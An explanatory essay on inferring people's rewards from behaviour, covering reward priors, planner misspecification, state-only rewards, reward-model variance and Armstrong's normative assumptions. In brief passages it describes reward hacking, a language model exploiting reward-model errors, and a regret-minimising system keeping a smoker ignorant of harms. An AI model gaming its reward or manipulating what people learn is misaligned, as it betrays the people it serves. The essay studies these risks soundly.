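Suppose the commuter can have breakfast at home on Sundays, which is worth $r_1$, or walk into town and choose between a bakery, worth $r_2$, and a market stall, worth $r_3$. The walk itself has zero reward, and there is no discounting. The three rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each breakfast has a one in three chance of being the best. The prior therefore implies a two in three chance that going into town is best. If another bakery opened, that chance would rise to three in four.

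A policy also specifies what she would do in town if she were there, so there are four policies. The two that keep her at home, one for each choice in town, each have probability 1/6. The two that take her into town each have probability 1/3. In their first proposition on this subject, Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments a uniform prior over rewards gives different weights to different deterministic policies, assuming an optimal planner. Their proof uses an example with the same structure, in which one of four policies gets 1/6 of the weight instead of 1/4.

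Their second proposition extends this to the two noisy planners. The proof uses one state with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and α or 1/β equal to 1. A person who takes each action half the time gets a weight of 2, while one who takes the first action a third of the time gets 2 − log 2, or about 1.31. Choice probabilities depend on the difference between the two rewards, and more pairs of rewards in this range have a small difference than a large one. The prior therefore gives more weight to people with weak preferences.

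Whether to call this a bias depends on what ought to be equal. Lazzati and Metelli want equal weights for policies because they assume no knowledge about the expert. But if somebody's tastes are unknown, it seems reasonable to expect her to go where there is more to choose from. Giving the four policies 1/4 each would also treat the breakfasts unequally, since breakfast at home would be best half the time and each breakfast in town a quarter of the time.

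### A corrected prior and its average reward

To even out the policies, Lazzati and Metelli limit the value of each state and the *advantage* of each action (how far it falls below the best one available) instead of the rewards. For the optimal planner, they also scale the limit on values differently for each policy. They then weight all rewards within the limits equally and prove that every deterministic policy gets the same weight. For the noisy planners, they prove the same for all policies that give each action at least some minimum probability.

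The corrected prior depends on the environment and on the planner, which would be strange for a belief about somebody's tastes. Lazzati and Metelli accept this, and describe the prior as a mathematical tool, not a claim about where the expert's reward came from. They also show that the prior can become uneven again when the environment changes, which is when the choice of reward matters most. In their example, with limits of 1 and 2, the figures imply that one of two policies in the new environment gets a third of the weight and the other two thirds.

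Average-case planning needs only the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid* of the feasible set. For each planner, they find a short formula for calculating it. Adding a constant to the centroid or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best policy in their setting, so they choose the simplest version.

| Planner | Centroid for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
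| Optimal | 1 if the person takes $a$ in $s$, 0 if she takes another action there, and 1/k if she never visits $s$ ($k$ is the number of actions) |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log of π(a \| s) divided by the probability of her most frequent action in $s$ |

The formulas for the noisy planners assume that the person visits every state. All three are easy to estimate from records of behaviour without a model of the environment.

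On the states that the person visits, the first centroid, which is the average of every explanation within the limits, is $R_\pi$. This reward assigns 1 to whatever the person does, and Armstrong and Mindermann used it in their greedy pair as an example of an absurdly uninformative explanation.

Under the optimal planner, every feasible reward equals the value of the current state, minus the discounted value of the states that follow, plus the advantage of the action. The limits on values are symmetrical around zero, so the values average out to zero and only the advantages remain. These are zero for the action that the person takes and equally negative, on average, for all the others. The average reward therefore depends only on whether the person takes the action, not on where the action leads.

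For the states she visits, the average does not depend on weighting the policies equally. Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the centroid for priors that favour some policies over others, and only the entries for unvisited states change. The entries for visited states depend on the limits set on values and advantages. A researcher who set different limits, perhaps because some mistakes are known to be worse than others, would get a different average.

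The maximum entropy centroid is similar. It is Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward with the value of every state set to zero, so it treats every preference as immediate. If the person was undecided between two actions, each scores log ½, or −0.69, so a system planning with this reward has a reason to avoid places where she had two equally good options. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a 2017 study by Justin Fu and co-authors had already shown that this reward can lead to errors in new environments.

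Lazzati and Metelli prove that in the original environment, the best policies for the centroids are also best for the person's true reward, provided the planner is right. They also prove that in a new environment without added constraints, the best policy for the centroid is the person's old policy, whatever has changed, if she was optimal and visited every state. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational person, except that the system always takes her most frequent action. So even after the direct train became the faster one, the system would send the commuter by the route with the change every morning, which is the kind of copying that inferring a reward was meant to avoid.

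### The gridworld simulations

When the person has visited only some of the states, the system must infer more. Lazzati and Metelli tested this case on a ten-by-ten grid with four actions for moving and one for staying put. In the deployment environment, they reversed the moves, so the left action moved the agent right, and in some runs they also closed off some squares.

They compared the centroid's policy with a "mimic" policy, which they calculated directly to match the demonstrator's visits to each square, and its actions there, as closely as possible. The two were quite similar. Both went to squares the demonstrator had visited and repeated the demonstrated actions there, but the mimic policy favoured the most visited squares, while the centroid weighted them all equally. With γ = 0.9 and an obstacle in the way, the mimic policy still went round it, but the centroid policy went to nearer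 squares instead. With γ = 0.99, both went round.

Two simpler methods did worse when judged by eye. Copying the old policy directly often produced meaningless movements, and planning with an arbitrary feasible reward produced behaviour largely unrelated to the demonstrator's.

These simulations include no true reward, so they don't measure a shortfall. They show that the rule replays the demonstrator's actions, but not that the demonstrator would have wanted it to. If the right arrow now moves her left, a demonstrator who pressed it to reach a square on the right should stop, while one who just liked pressing it should carry on. The grids were also small and their moves deterministic, and the method received the exact policy on every square that the demonstrator visited. Lazzati and Metelli say that the method doesn't yet extend to large or continuous environments, and that broader studies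 are needed to show where it generalises well.

### Planning for the worst candidate

A worst-case rule requires limits on the candidates but no weights. At the café, the system's orders depend on how large x can be in either direction.

| Limit on x | Days with the surprise dish | Worst average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 44% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 49% | 40 |

With a limit of 1, fish can't be attractive enough to beat the sandwich. With no limit, every policy's worst case is infinitely bad, so the rule ranks them all equally. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where the same thing happens, and add that nobody knows what bias a particular set of limits introduces. Worst-case policies can also be too cautious and are generally hard to compute.

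In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli apply the worst-case idea to any use of a reward function, including planning, predicting a preference and reporting the reward itself. Let $x$ now stand for whatever the system has to output, and let $\mathcal{L}(R,x)$ be the loss from that output if $R$ is the true reward. The system chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss, which is

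$$\mathcal{I} = \min_x\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}_\pi} \mathcal{L}(R, x)$$

They call $\mathcal{I}$ the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use. It improves on Skalse and colleagues' yes-or-no test for harmless ambiguity, because a small loss may be acceptable. If $\mathcal{I}$ is too large, the researcher has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

Their simulated example concerns Alice, who drives along a road and cares to different degrees about passing a ball, a square and a triangle. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The system has six pieces of information about her preferences, and must estimate how much better it is for her to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible rewards give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the system reports the midpoint:

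$$\frac{1.02 + (-0.62)}{2} = 0.20, \qquad \text{with a worst error of} \qquad \frac{1.02 - (-0.62)}{2} = 0.82$$

An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64. Halving the worst error is worthwhile, but the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the six pieces of information still don't determine which way Alice would prefer to steer.

If the task is to report a reward, the worst-case choice can lie outside the feasible set, as the centre of a ring lies in the hole. The system would then report a reward that doesn't explain the person's behaviour, though it is close to all the rewards that do.

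### Treating a written reward as evidence

Caution can also help when a designer writes down a reward instead of demonstrating behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. A designer usually has particular situations in mind, and the reward may fail in others.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the central assumption, which is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their true standards, in the training environment. With $\tilde{R}$ for the written reward, $R$ for the true one and $\pi_{\tilde{R}}$ for the policy that the written reward produces in training, this gives

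$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, J_R(\pi_{\tilde{R}})\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann planner again, with the designer as the person and choosing a reward as the action. Combining it with a prior over $R$ gives a posterior over what the designer really wants.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a route planner that subtracts one point for every ten minutes of travel, and tests it on a network of trains. The planner is then used in a coastal town where a ferry is 20 minutes faster than the train, so the written reward scores the ferry 2 points higher. The train network had no ferries, so the written reward is consistent with the designer liking or disliking them for reasons other than time. If the prior allows ferries to be up to 5 points better or worse than trains for those reasons, the ferry could be 3 points worse overall, and a planner that guards against the worst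 case takes the train. If the prior allows a difference of only 1 point either way, the ferry is at least 1 point better overall, and the same planner takes it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate methods can reduce harmful side effects and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way the designer never intended. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the approach to several training environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them as joint evidence about one true reward. This is easier for the designer and performs better overall. A designer who adds a ferry port to the training environments also supplies evidence that would otherwise have to come from the prior.

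### Keeping the uncertainty and asking

A system can also put off the choice. In an *assistance* method, the system starts out uncertain about the person's reward, helps where it can, and learns from what the person does and says. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors gave an early formal version in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a system that uses inverse reward design can ask its user about the states where its uncertainty is high. In more recent active methods, such as the one in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner chooses what data to ask for.

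Asking has an advantage over the other rules because a question about the new situation can separate rewards that years of old orders could not. If the café system asks the commuter whether she would like the surprise dish now that it is usually fish, and she answers correctly, her answer is enough to choose today's lunch, even though the exact value of x stays unknown.

But the system needs a prior to decide when a question is worth the interruption. If all values of x between −10 and 10 are equally likely, always ordering the sandwich falls short of the best order by 1.5 points on average, so the system should ask if the interruption would lose her fewer points than that. With limits of −100 and 100, the threshold rises to 19.5 points. With limits of −1 and 1, the sandwich is always the best order and asking gains nothing, so the system never asks and never finds out that the limits were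 too narrow.

The system also needs a model of how people answer. Answering is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it as much as to smoking. The commuter may say yes because she likes fish, wants the system to stop asking, or hasn't noticed that the odds have changed, and each explanation assumes a different planner.

Even when we agree on how people's answers depend on reward, those answers can fail to determine the reward function, as the commuter's ranking of the café's dishes did. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that if people compare two equally long stretches of behaviour only by the total reward in each, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change their answers. In tasks that can end early, however, it may change the best policy. If each stretch is a single step, the answers also give no information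 about γ.

Asking the person therefore leaves only part of the choice to her. She decides the cases that the system raises with her, as far as it interprets her correctly. The prior and its limits determine which cases it raises, what it does in all the others, and what it does while it waits for a reply. At the café, bringing her nothing until she answers scores one point less than bringing the sandwich, and if her train leaves before she answers, the system will have made the choice for her by waiting.

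## Constraints set by the designer

Whoever built the café system set the limits on how much the commuter could like fish. Designers also narrow the candidates when they assume a planner, decide what a reward may depend on, fix its scale, and pick software whose defaults favour some rewards over others. Each constraint may rest on a fact about the person or the task, on the designer's convenience, or on a view of what the system should do. Observation can refute a claimed fact, but a constraint chosen for convenience may not involve any factual claim.

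### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Suppose the observer assumes planner $f$ while the person follows planner $g$. The observer sees $g(R)$ and looks for a reward $\hat{R}$ that would explain it under $f$. The assumption tolerates the error if, for every true reward $R$,

$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R) \;\Longrightarrow\; \hat{R} \text{ and } R \text{ have the same best policies}$$

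A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α |

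Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann planner can still reveal which option a person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to her. Suppose the commuter picks the better option on 95% of occasions, whatever is at stake. An observer who assumes β = 1 will conclude that the better option is always worth about 3 points more to her than the alternative, whether the choice concerns a seat by the window or a hospital appointment. If a system had to give up either the seat or the appointment for her, his estimates would give it no basis for choosing between them.

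The evening smoker breaks the condition if he would rather not smoke, because he takes the worse action most often. People with no bias in the ordinary sense can break it too. Suppose the commuter follows the maximum causal entropy planner with α = 1, and the route with the change is worth 0.3 points less to her than the direct train. The planner adds a bonus of 0.62 points for being free to take either onward train, so she still changes on 58% of mornings. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that she prefers to change.

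None of the three planners tolerates an error in the discount rate, however small. On the Saturday walk, the commuter's γ was 0.9 and walking was worth 3 points more to her than staying at home. With $w$, $b$ and $h$ again as the rewards for the first half, the second half and home, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 looks for rewards with

$$w + 0.89\,b - h = 3$$

One solution is b = −400 and w − h = 359, which describes a woman who loves the way to the bridge and hates the lake. Under this reward and her actual γ, walking is worth 359 − 360 = −1 compared with staying at home, so a system that planned with that γ would keep her there. A system that also planned with γ = 0.89 would still send her walking, because the two errors cancel on this walk.

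Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for exact opposites. They prove that an observer with a slightly wrong discount rate or transition probabilities can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between unrelated rewards. As with the café's dishes, a slight mistake has this large an effect only when the rewards are enormous. If the designer limited every reward on the walk to between −20 and 20, no solution would keep the commuter at home, but the designer would have to justify that limit separately.

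Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy, such as those from watching too few mornings. The proof uses rewards that are nearly zero everywhere, where a tiny change can reverse every preference, so excluding such rewards would be natural. In practice, errors in the inferred reward may also shrink gradually. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong planners caused large errors but more accurate planners caused smaller ones. They also cite a 2020 study by Freedman and co-authors on wrong assumptions about which options a person had. Such assumptions can be catastrophic. For instance, an observer who didn't know that the commuter's season ticket excluded the direct train would think she disliked that train.

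### The wrong kind of discounting

An observer can also assume the wrong form of discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), exercise (−16) and later enjoy the benefits (30). Like the evening smoker, she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before she buys, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

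Exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences never reverse as time passes. Suppose an observer sees someone pay for a membership and then go home instead of using it. If the observer assumes that she is an optimal planner with exponential discounting, and that going home has a reward of 0, the observer has to conclude that paying for the unused membership doesn't reduce her reward. A system acting on that inferred reward might renew the membership.

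Skalse and Abate prove that even when a person is known to discount hyperbolically, as she does, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their reward to identify the best policy. The meaning of "best" is also open to interpretation, since the plan she makes before buying includes exercise and the one she makes afterwards doesn't. A designer who chooses the earlier plan is judging what the system should do for her.

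The assumed planner is supposed to describe the person, yet Skalse and Abate point out that researchers in reinforcement learning typically choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Some assumptions about the planner are easy to check. If the commuter's lapses don't become rarer when the consequences are worse, she isn't Boltzmann-rational, and many unused memberships are a sign that she doesn't discount exponentially. These checks work only if her reward stays the same, because a change in reward could explain the same evidence.

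### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the candidates by requiring the reward to depend only on the state. Their method trains two networks against each other. One network, the *discriminator*, tries to tell the expert's steps from the system's, while the system's policy tries to make its own steps pass for the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

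$$D = \frac{\exp f}{\exp f + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π is the system's current policy and $f$ is a function that the discriminator learns. Once the policy matches the expert's exactly, the discriminator can only guess, so D = ½ and f = log π(a | s). Used as a reward, this $f$ pays the system for copying the expert, like the maximum entropy average that Lazzati and Metelli later derived.

To separate the expert's goal from the expert's habits, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

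$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $h$ absorbs potential shaping, and $g$ is the reward used in a new environment. The method was tested on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. A policy in such an environment has 48 independent numbers, while a reward that depends only on the state has 16 unknowns, so the behaviour usually leaves little ambiguity about the reward. The method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and this reward still led to optimal behaviour after the transition probabilities changed. When the reward could also depend on the action, the resulting policy did little better than acting at random.

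Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about this approach under maximum causal entropy. In it, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If the true reward depends only on the state and all states are linked, then a state-only reward that explains the behaviour should work under any transition probabilities. They also prove a converse, that a reward which works under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state.

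The Saturday walk shows why the links matter. If we attach the reward for each half of the walk to the place it leads to, the lake reward gives 0 for the bridge and 10 for the lake, while the stroll reward gives 4.5 and 5. Both rewards now depend only on the state, and both still explain her walks, because she can reach the lake only by crossing the bridge and has no other choice once she is on the bridge. Suppose the bridge also had a bench, and she collected the bridge's reward again for every step she sat there. Under the stroll reward she would stay, because sitting there indefinitely is worth up to 45 points, but under the lake reward she would carry on to the lake.

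The theorem doesn't seem to account for chance. If the commuter can order, wait at the café's counter or leave, all the states in the café are linked, but her old orders still don't show how much she values each plate, fish or mushrooms. The theorem therefore appears to need actions whose outcomes are certain, or enough different gambles to work out the value of each plate.

Fu and colleagues also tested transfer with simulated bodies. In a small maze, they moved the gap in a wall from the left to the right. The state-only version of their method was the only one that consistently led to the goal, while the copied policy and the action-dependent rewards tended to lead towards the old path, which was now blocked. They then learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, shrank and disabled its two front legs, and used the reward to train it again.

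| Method used for the disabled ant | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Training with the true reward | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method, reward that can depend on actions | −44.8 |
| Copying the policy learned with four legs | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The earlier adversarial method evaluates whole trajectories at once and did badly even on the original task, so comparing against it gives only weak evidence about the restriction's effect.

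The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward but 892 with a state-only one, below the 988 that Fu and colleagues list for random behaviour. Later work still used the restriction. *oIRL* (2020) learns a state-only reward for each of several *options*, which are sub-policies that can last for many steps.

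Fu and colleagues chose state-only rewards because they wanted rewards that would work in other environments. This choice reflects a view of what the system should do, and the reward describes the person accurately only if she doesn't mind how outcomes come about. The commuter may care whether she walks to the lake or someone drives her there. The designer can add "arrived on foot" to the state, but only after deciding that it might matter. An advantage of a reward with few unknowns is that the designer can see when it fails. If no state-only reward reproduces her behaviour even in the original environment, she probably cares about something besides the state.

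### Features and baselines

A designer can also limit the reward to a few features. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) does this for language models with a method called PARED, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone. A practitioner chooses a small set of named features of a reply, and the reward can use only those. People can then inspect what the reward is based on, which makes mistakes easier to find.

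Leaving a feature out of the reward function doesn't remove its influence on behaviour. Suppose the only features of a journey are its length in minutes and its number of changes. If a commuter changes trains at a station because she likes the coffee there, an observer will conclude that she likes changing trains. The mistake becomes apparent if the café closes and she switches to the direct train, because her old route still takes the same time and has the same number of changes.

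*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* combines constraints on the candidate rewards with a rule for choosing among them. For each demonstrator, the designer sets a limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. It also requires the rewards for all state–action pairs to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that scaling a reward up or down doesn't produce a new candidate. One optional constraint discourages rewards that make unseen actions look optimal, and another records known gaps in quality between demonstrators.

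Many candidates can survive, including one that gives every state–action pair the same reward. The method then chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy that somebody knows, or assumes, to be much worse:

$$\hat{R} \in \arg\max_{R}\; \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\left(\bar{d}(s,a) - d_{\text{base}}(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\bar{d}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the demonstrators spend, on average, taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_{\text{base}}$ is the same share for the baseline.

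Suppose the commuter spends half her bank holidays at the lake and half at the museum, and never stays at home. Her declared limit is 0.1. If the baseline is somebody who goes to the museum on 80% of bank holidays and stays at home on the rest, the method assigns 0.6 to the lake, 0.4 to the museum and 0 to home. If the baseline is somebody who goes to the lake instead of the museum, the lake and museum rewards swap. With a limit of 0.3, the split widens to 0.8 and 0.2. The commuter behaves the same way in every case, so which outing she appears to prefer depends on the baseline, and how strongly depends on the limit.

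The method did well in tests where the true goal was known. One test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. However, a reward that is the same everywhere would score 0 on this measure, so a low shortfall shows only that the truly best policy does well under the learned reward, and other policies may do just as well.

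The other test avoids this problem. It used a small language model trained to judge answers to arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five calculation tools. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to a near-optimal one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, and a constant reward would have scored 50%.

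An untrained model is a poor baseline for arithmetic as a matter of fact, but calling somebody else's habits much worse than the commuter's is an opinion about how to spend a bank holiday. A designer can test how much the inferred reward depends on that opinion by trying several baselines. If the lake and the museum swap places in the inferred ranking when the baseline changes, her behaviour never supported a preference between them.

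The declared limits are claims about the demonstrators, and the method can't always detect false ones. On their own, even the strictest limits leave at least one candidate, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy equally good. A chosen reward that barely separates the demonstrators from the baseline is a warning sign, because either the limits have excluded the true reward or the baseline isn't much worse than the demonstrators. But limits that are slightly too strict may exclude the true reward without this warning. The researchers acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

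### Rewards written by a language model

Like a programming language with built-in psychological terms, a language model trained on human writing may favour sensible explanations of people, because it has learned a lot about what they usually want. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer rewards from an expert's recorded behaviour. The model writes candidate reward functions as code in an evolutionary search, which scores many candidates, keeps the better ones and produces variations on them.

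They tested the method on simulated robot bodies (MuJoCo), written instructions that an agent follows in a grid (BabyAI), and tasks in phone apps (AndroidWorld). They report that it efficiently learned highly accurate rewards, and that these rewards produced strong policies compared with imitation learning and with reinforcement learning on the true reward. When there were several tasks, the method also built up a library of reward code.

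A designer can read a reward function written as code, which is an advantage. If a program for the evening smoker gave one point per cigarette, anyone reading it could see that it ignored his wish to stop. The demonstrations still can't separate programs that explain them equally well, so the choice between these depends partly on the language model's biases. The model would probably never propose that he is anti-rational and hates his daughter's visits, which is a sensible bias, but one that the demonstrations don't justify.

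The benchmarks suit this approach because programmers wrote their true rewards as code. Some of that code is public, so the language model may have been trained on it. A harder test would use experts with unusual goals, such as a robot that walks backwards or a phone user who wants every notification left unread. If the language model still wrote code that rewarded walking forwards or clearing the notifications, its bias towards common goals would have overridden the evidence from the expert's behaviour.

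### Equally accurate rewards that train different policies

Choices about a network's design, the penalty on its weights, the mix of training data and when to stop training also narrow the candidates, without anyone defending those choices. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that such choices can matter even when every preference is still ordered correctly. They study the common method in which developers train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of outputs, then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly.

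Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model answering a passenger's question gives a good reply half the time, a fair one half the time, and almost never a bad one.

| Reward model | Good reply | Fair reply | Bad reply | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.0001 |

Both reward models rank the replies perfectly and use the same scale. The last column shows the *reward variance*, which is the average squared difference between a reply's score and the mean score, taken over the replies the language model currently gives. At the start of training, model A pushes the language model towards the good reply 50 times as hard as model B does.

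Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of language model, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and quick with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate one can succeed by giving a high score to a single good output, even if it ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

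In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on the same scale. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111. The other five had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and were 59% to 66% accurate on the language model's own outputs. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. Across all the rewards they used, the rise in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The second correlation is negative partly because they included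 the squeezed model.

By the test Skalse and colleagues proposed, the ambiguity between models A and B would be harmless if the aim were to find the best policy, since both models score the good reply highest. But developers usually stop after a few passes through the data and use whatever policy training has reached by then. Under B, that policy may hardly differ from the one they started with.

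Accuracy matters more the longer training runs. In the experiments, some inaccurate reward models made the true reward level off early, and it could then fall as the language model learned to exploit their errors. Accuracy is also enough for *best-of-N sampling*, where a system generates several outputs and returns the highest-scoring one, and A and B would always pick the same output.

Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models to train several language models, and no reward model raised the true reward most for every language model. One of the four had the highest variance across all the language models and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in the true reward.

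A wide gap between scores may be convenient for training, but it isn't evidence that the person cares strongly. Developers can test how much such defaults matter by training copies of the same language model, each with a different but equally accurate reward model, and comparing how the copies behave. Checking only how well the reward models rank pairs of outputs would miss the difference between A and B.

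## Letting the person's own reflection decide

A designer who can't tell whether the evening smoker wants his cigarettes could ask him. The smoker has lived with his cravings for years, and the designer is trying to infer his reward function. Stuart Armstrong, who with Sören Mindermann proved that any reward fits any behaviour, has tried to turn this idea into a procedure. He began with felt regret, the feeling of having chosen wrongly, not the shortfall in reward that technical papers call regret.

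### What felt regret adds

Suppose the observer gives equal probability to two pairs. A cigarette is worth 1 to the smoker under the rational pair and −1 under the urge-driven pair. After smoking a cigarette, the smoker says he wishes he hadn't. His words are behaviour too, so the observer can't tell from them alone which pair is correct.

Armstrong therefore adds the normative assumption that felt regret, when people express it, is usually accurate. Say that a man who dislikes his cigarettes expresses regret on 80% of evenings, and a man who likes them on 10%. Then

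$$\frac{P(\text{urge-driven} \mid \text{regret})}{P(\text{rational} \mid \text{regret})} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 8$$

and the probability of the urge-driven pair rises from 50% to 89%. The observer couldn't have got the 80% and the 10% from watching smokers, since he would first have to know which ones are contented.

The figures also depend on who is listening. In front of his doctor, even a contented smoker might express regret 70% of the time, so the same words would raise the probability only to 53%. Armstrong gives the similar example of someone thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present. One commenter on his proposal imagined a person who regrets every choice and whose regret would therefore carry no information.

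Felt regret can also help a simplicity prior choose between reward functions. In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the iPhone. If her regret is accurate, she prefers the sword. But an anti-rational person might say the same thing if she wanted the sword, wanted to hide this, and was hopeless at lying. If she had also tried to get the sword, a planner that is anti-rational about everything would no longer fit. The observer would need one that is rational about getting presents and anti-rational about discussing them, which takes longer to describe than a fully rational planner. The fully rational planner's advantage shrinks once the observer has to specify when regret is sincere, because that description is also long.

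Armstrong warns against relying on regret alone, because a system might then simply minimise regret, for example by making sure the smoker never learned what cigarettes do to his lungs.

### Answers, emotions and narratives

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers using everything else people say about what they value. People lie and fool themselves, so a system would need to know which statements to trust. Researchers could train it on true and false statements, but people would have to label them. If the smoker says he wants to quit and then says he was being honest, the second statement is no more reliable than the first. If his friends judge his honesty instead, the system inherits their biases.

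Armstrong then asks how people tell a bias from a value. Almost everyone calls it a bias when an irrelevant number, such as the digits of a social security number, affects what people will pay. In a second version, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and Armstrong would bet that the complimented buyers offer more. In a third, the buyers also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The offers might change by the same amount each time, but Armstrong would call the third change perfectly rational and place the second somewhere between bias and rationality. These are his judgements about imagined experiments, though many readers will probably share them.

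His explanation is that people understand themselves through narratives built around a few large emotions, such as shame and joy. A public insult fits such a narrative but a random number doesn't, so people count only the insult as a reason to pay less. They treat small, isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without becoming different people. On this view, rationality is mostly a theory about which influences shouldn't affect our choices.

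A commenter applied this to *money pumps*, which are series of trades that leave a person with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. People often use them to show that such preferences are irrational. The commenter pointed out that the person might simply enjoy the trades and be paying for entertainment. An observer can't rule this out without a view about what people care about, which can't be learned from watching the trades.

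Armstrong proposes teaching a system to recognise the main emotions and narratives before it interprets people's answers. He admits this still amounts to people answering questions, because somebody has to label the emotions, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. He suspects this approach would fail less badly than a system that invented its own categories, but he has not tested this.

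### From partial preferences to a utility function

Armstrong later developed these ideas into a research agenda for turning one person's preferences at one time into a utility function. This function scores whole states of the world and of the person, including their history.

The procedure begins with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons, in the person's own mental model, between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each comparison is weighted by how strongly she feels. Because these comparisons are part of her thinking and not just of her behaviour, the result that any reward fits any behaviour does not apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that counting them as preferences is a normative assumption. The observer also has to work out what represents "rich" in her brain, as he had to work out what represented "chance of winning" in Alice's.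 Armstrong would look for the internal variables that best predict the corresponding facts in the world.

At any moment a person has only a few comparisons in mind, so the procedure relies mostly on what she would think if asked. But a question can create a preference that wasn't there before. Armstrong therefore allows only *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short questions that leave her close to her ordinary state of mind. Someone could ask her whether she would like sushi, but not after giving her an hour of arguments about fishing. The procedure gives less weight to her answers about very strange situations, such as a world where plants are conscious.

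The procedure next groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to situations she has never considered, puts the results on a common scale and adds them up. Her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, then adjust the weights. In simplified form,

$$U_H = \sum_i m_i\, w_i\, U_i$$

where $U_i$ is one of the extended preferences, $w_i$ is its weight and $m_i$ is the adjustment.

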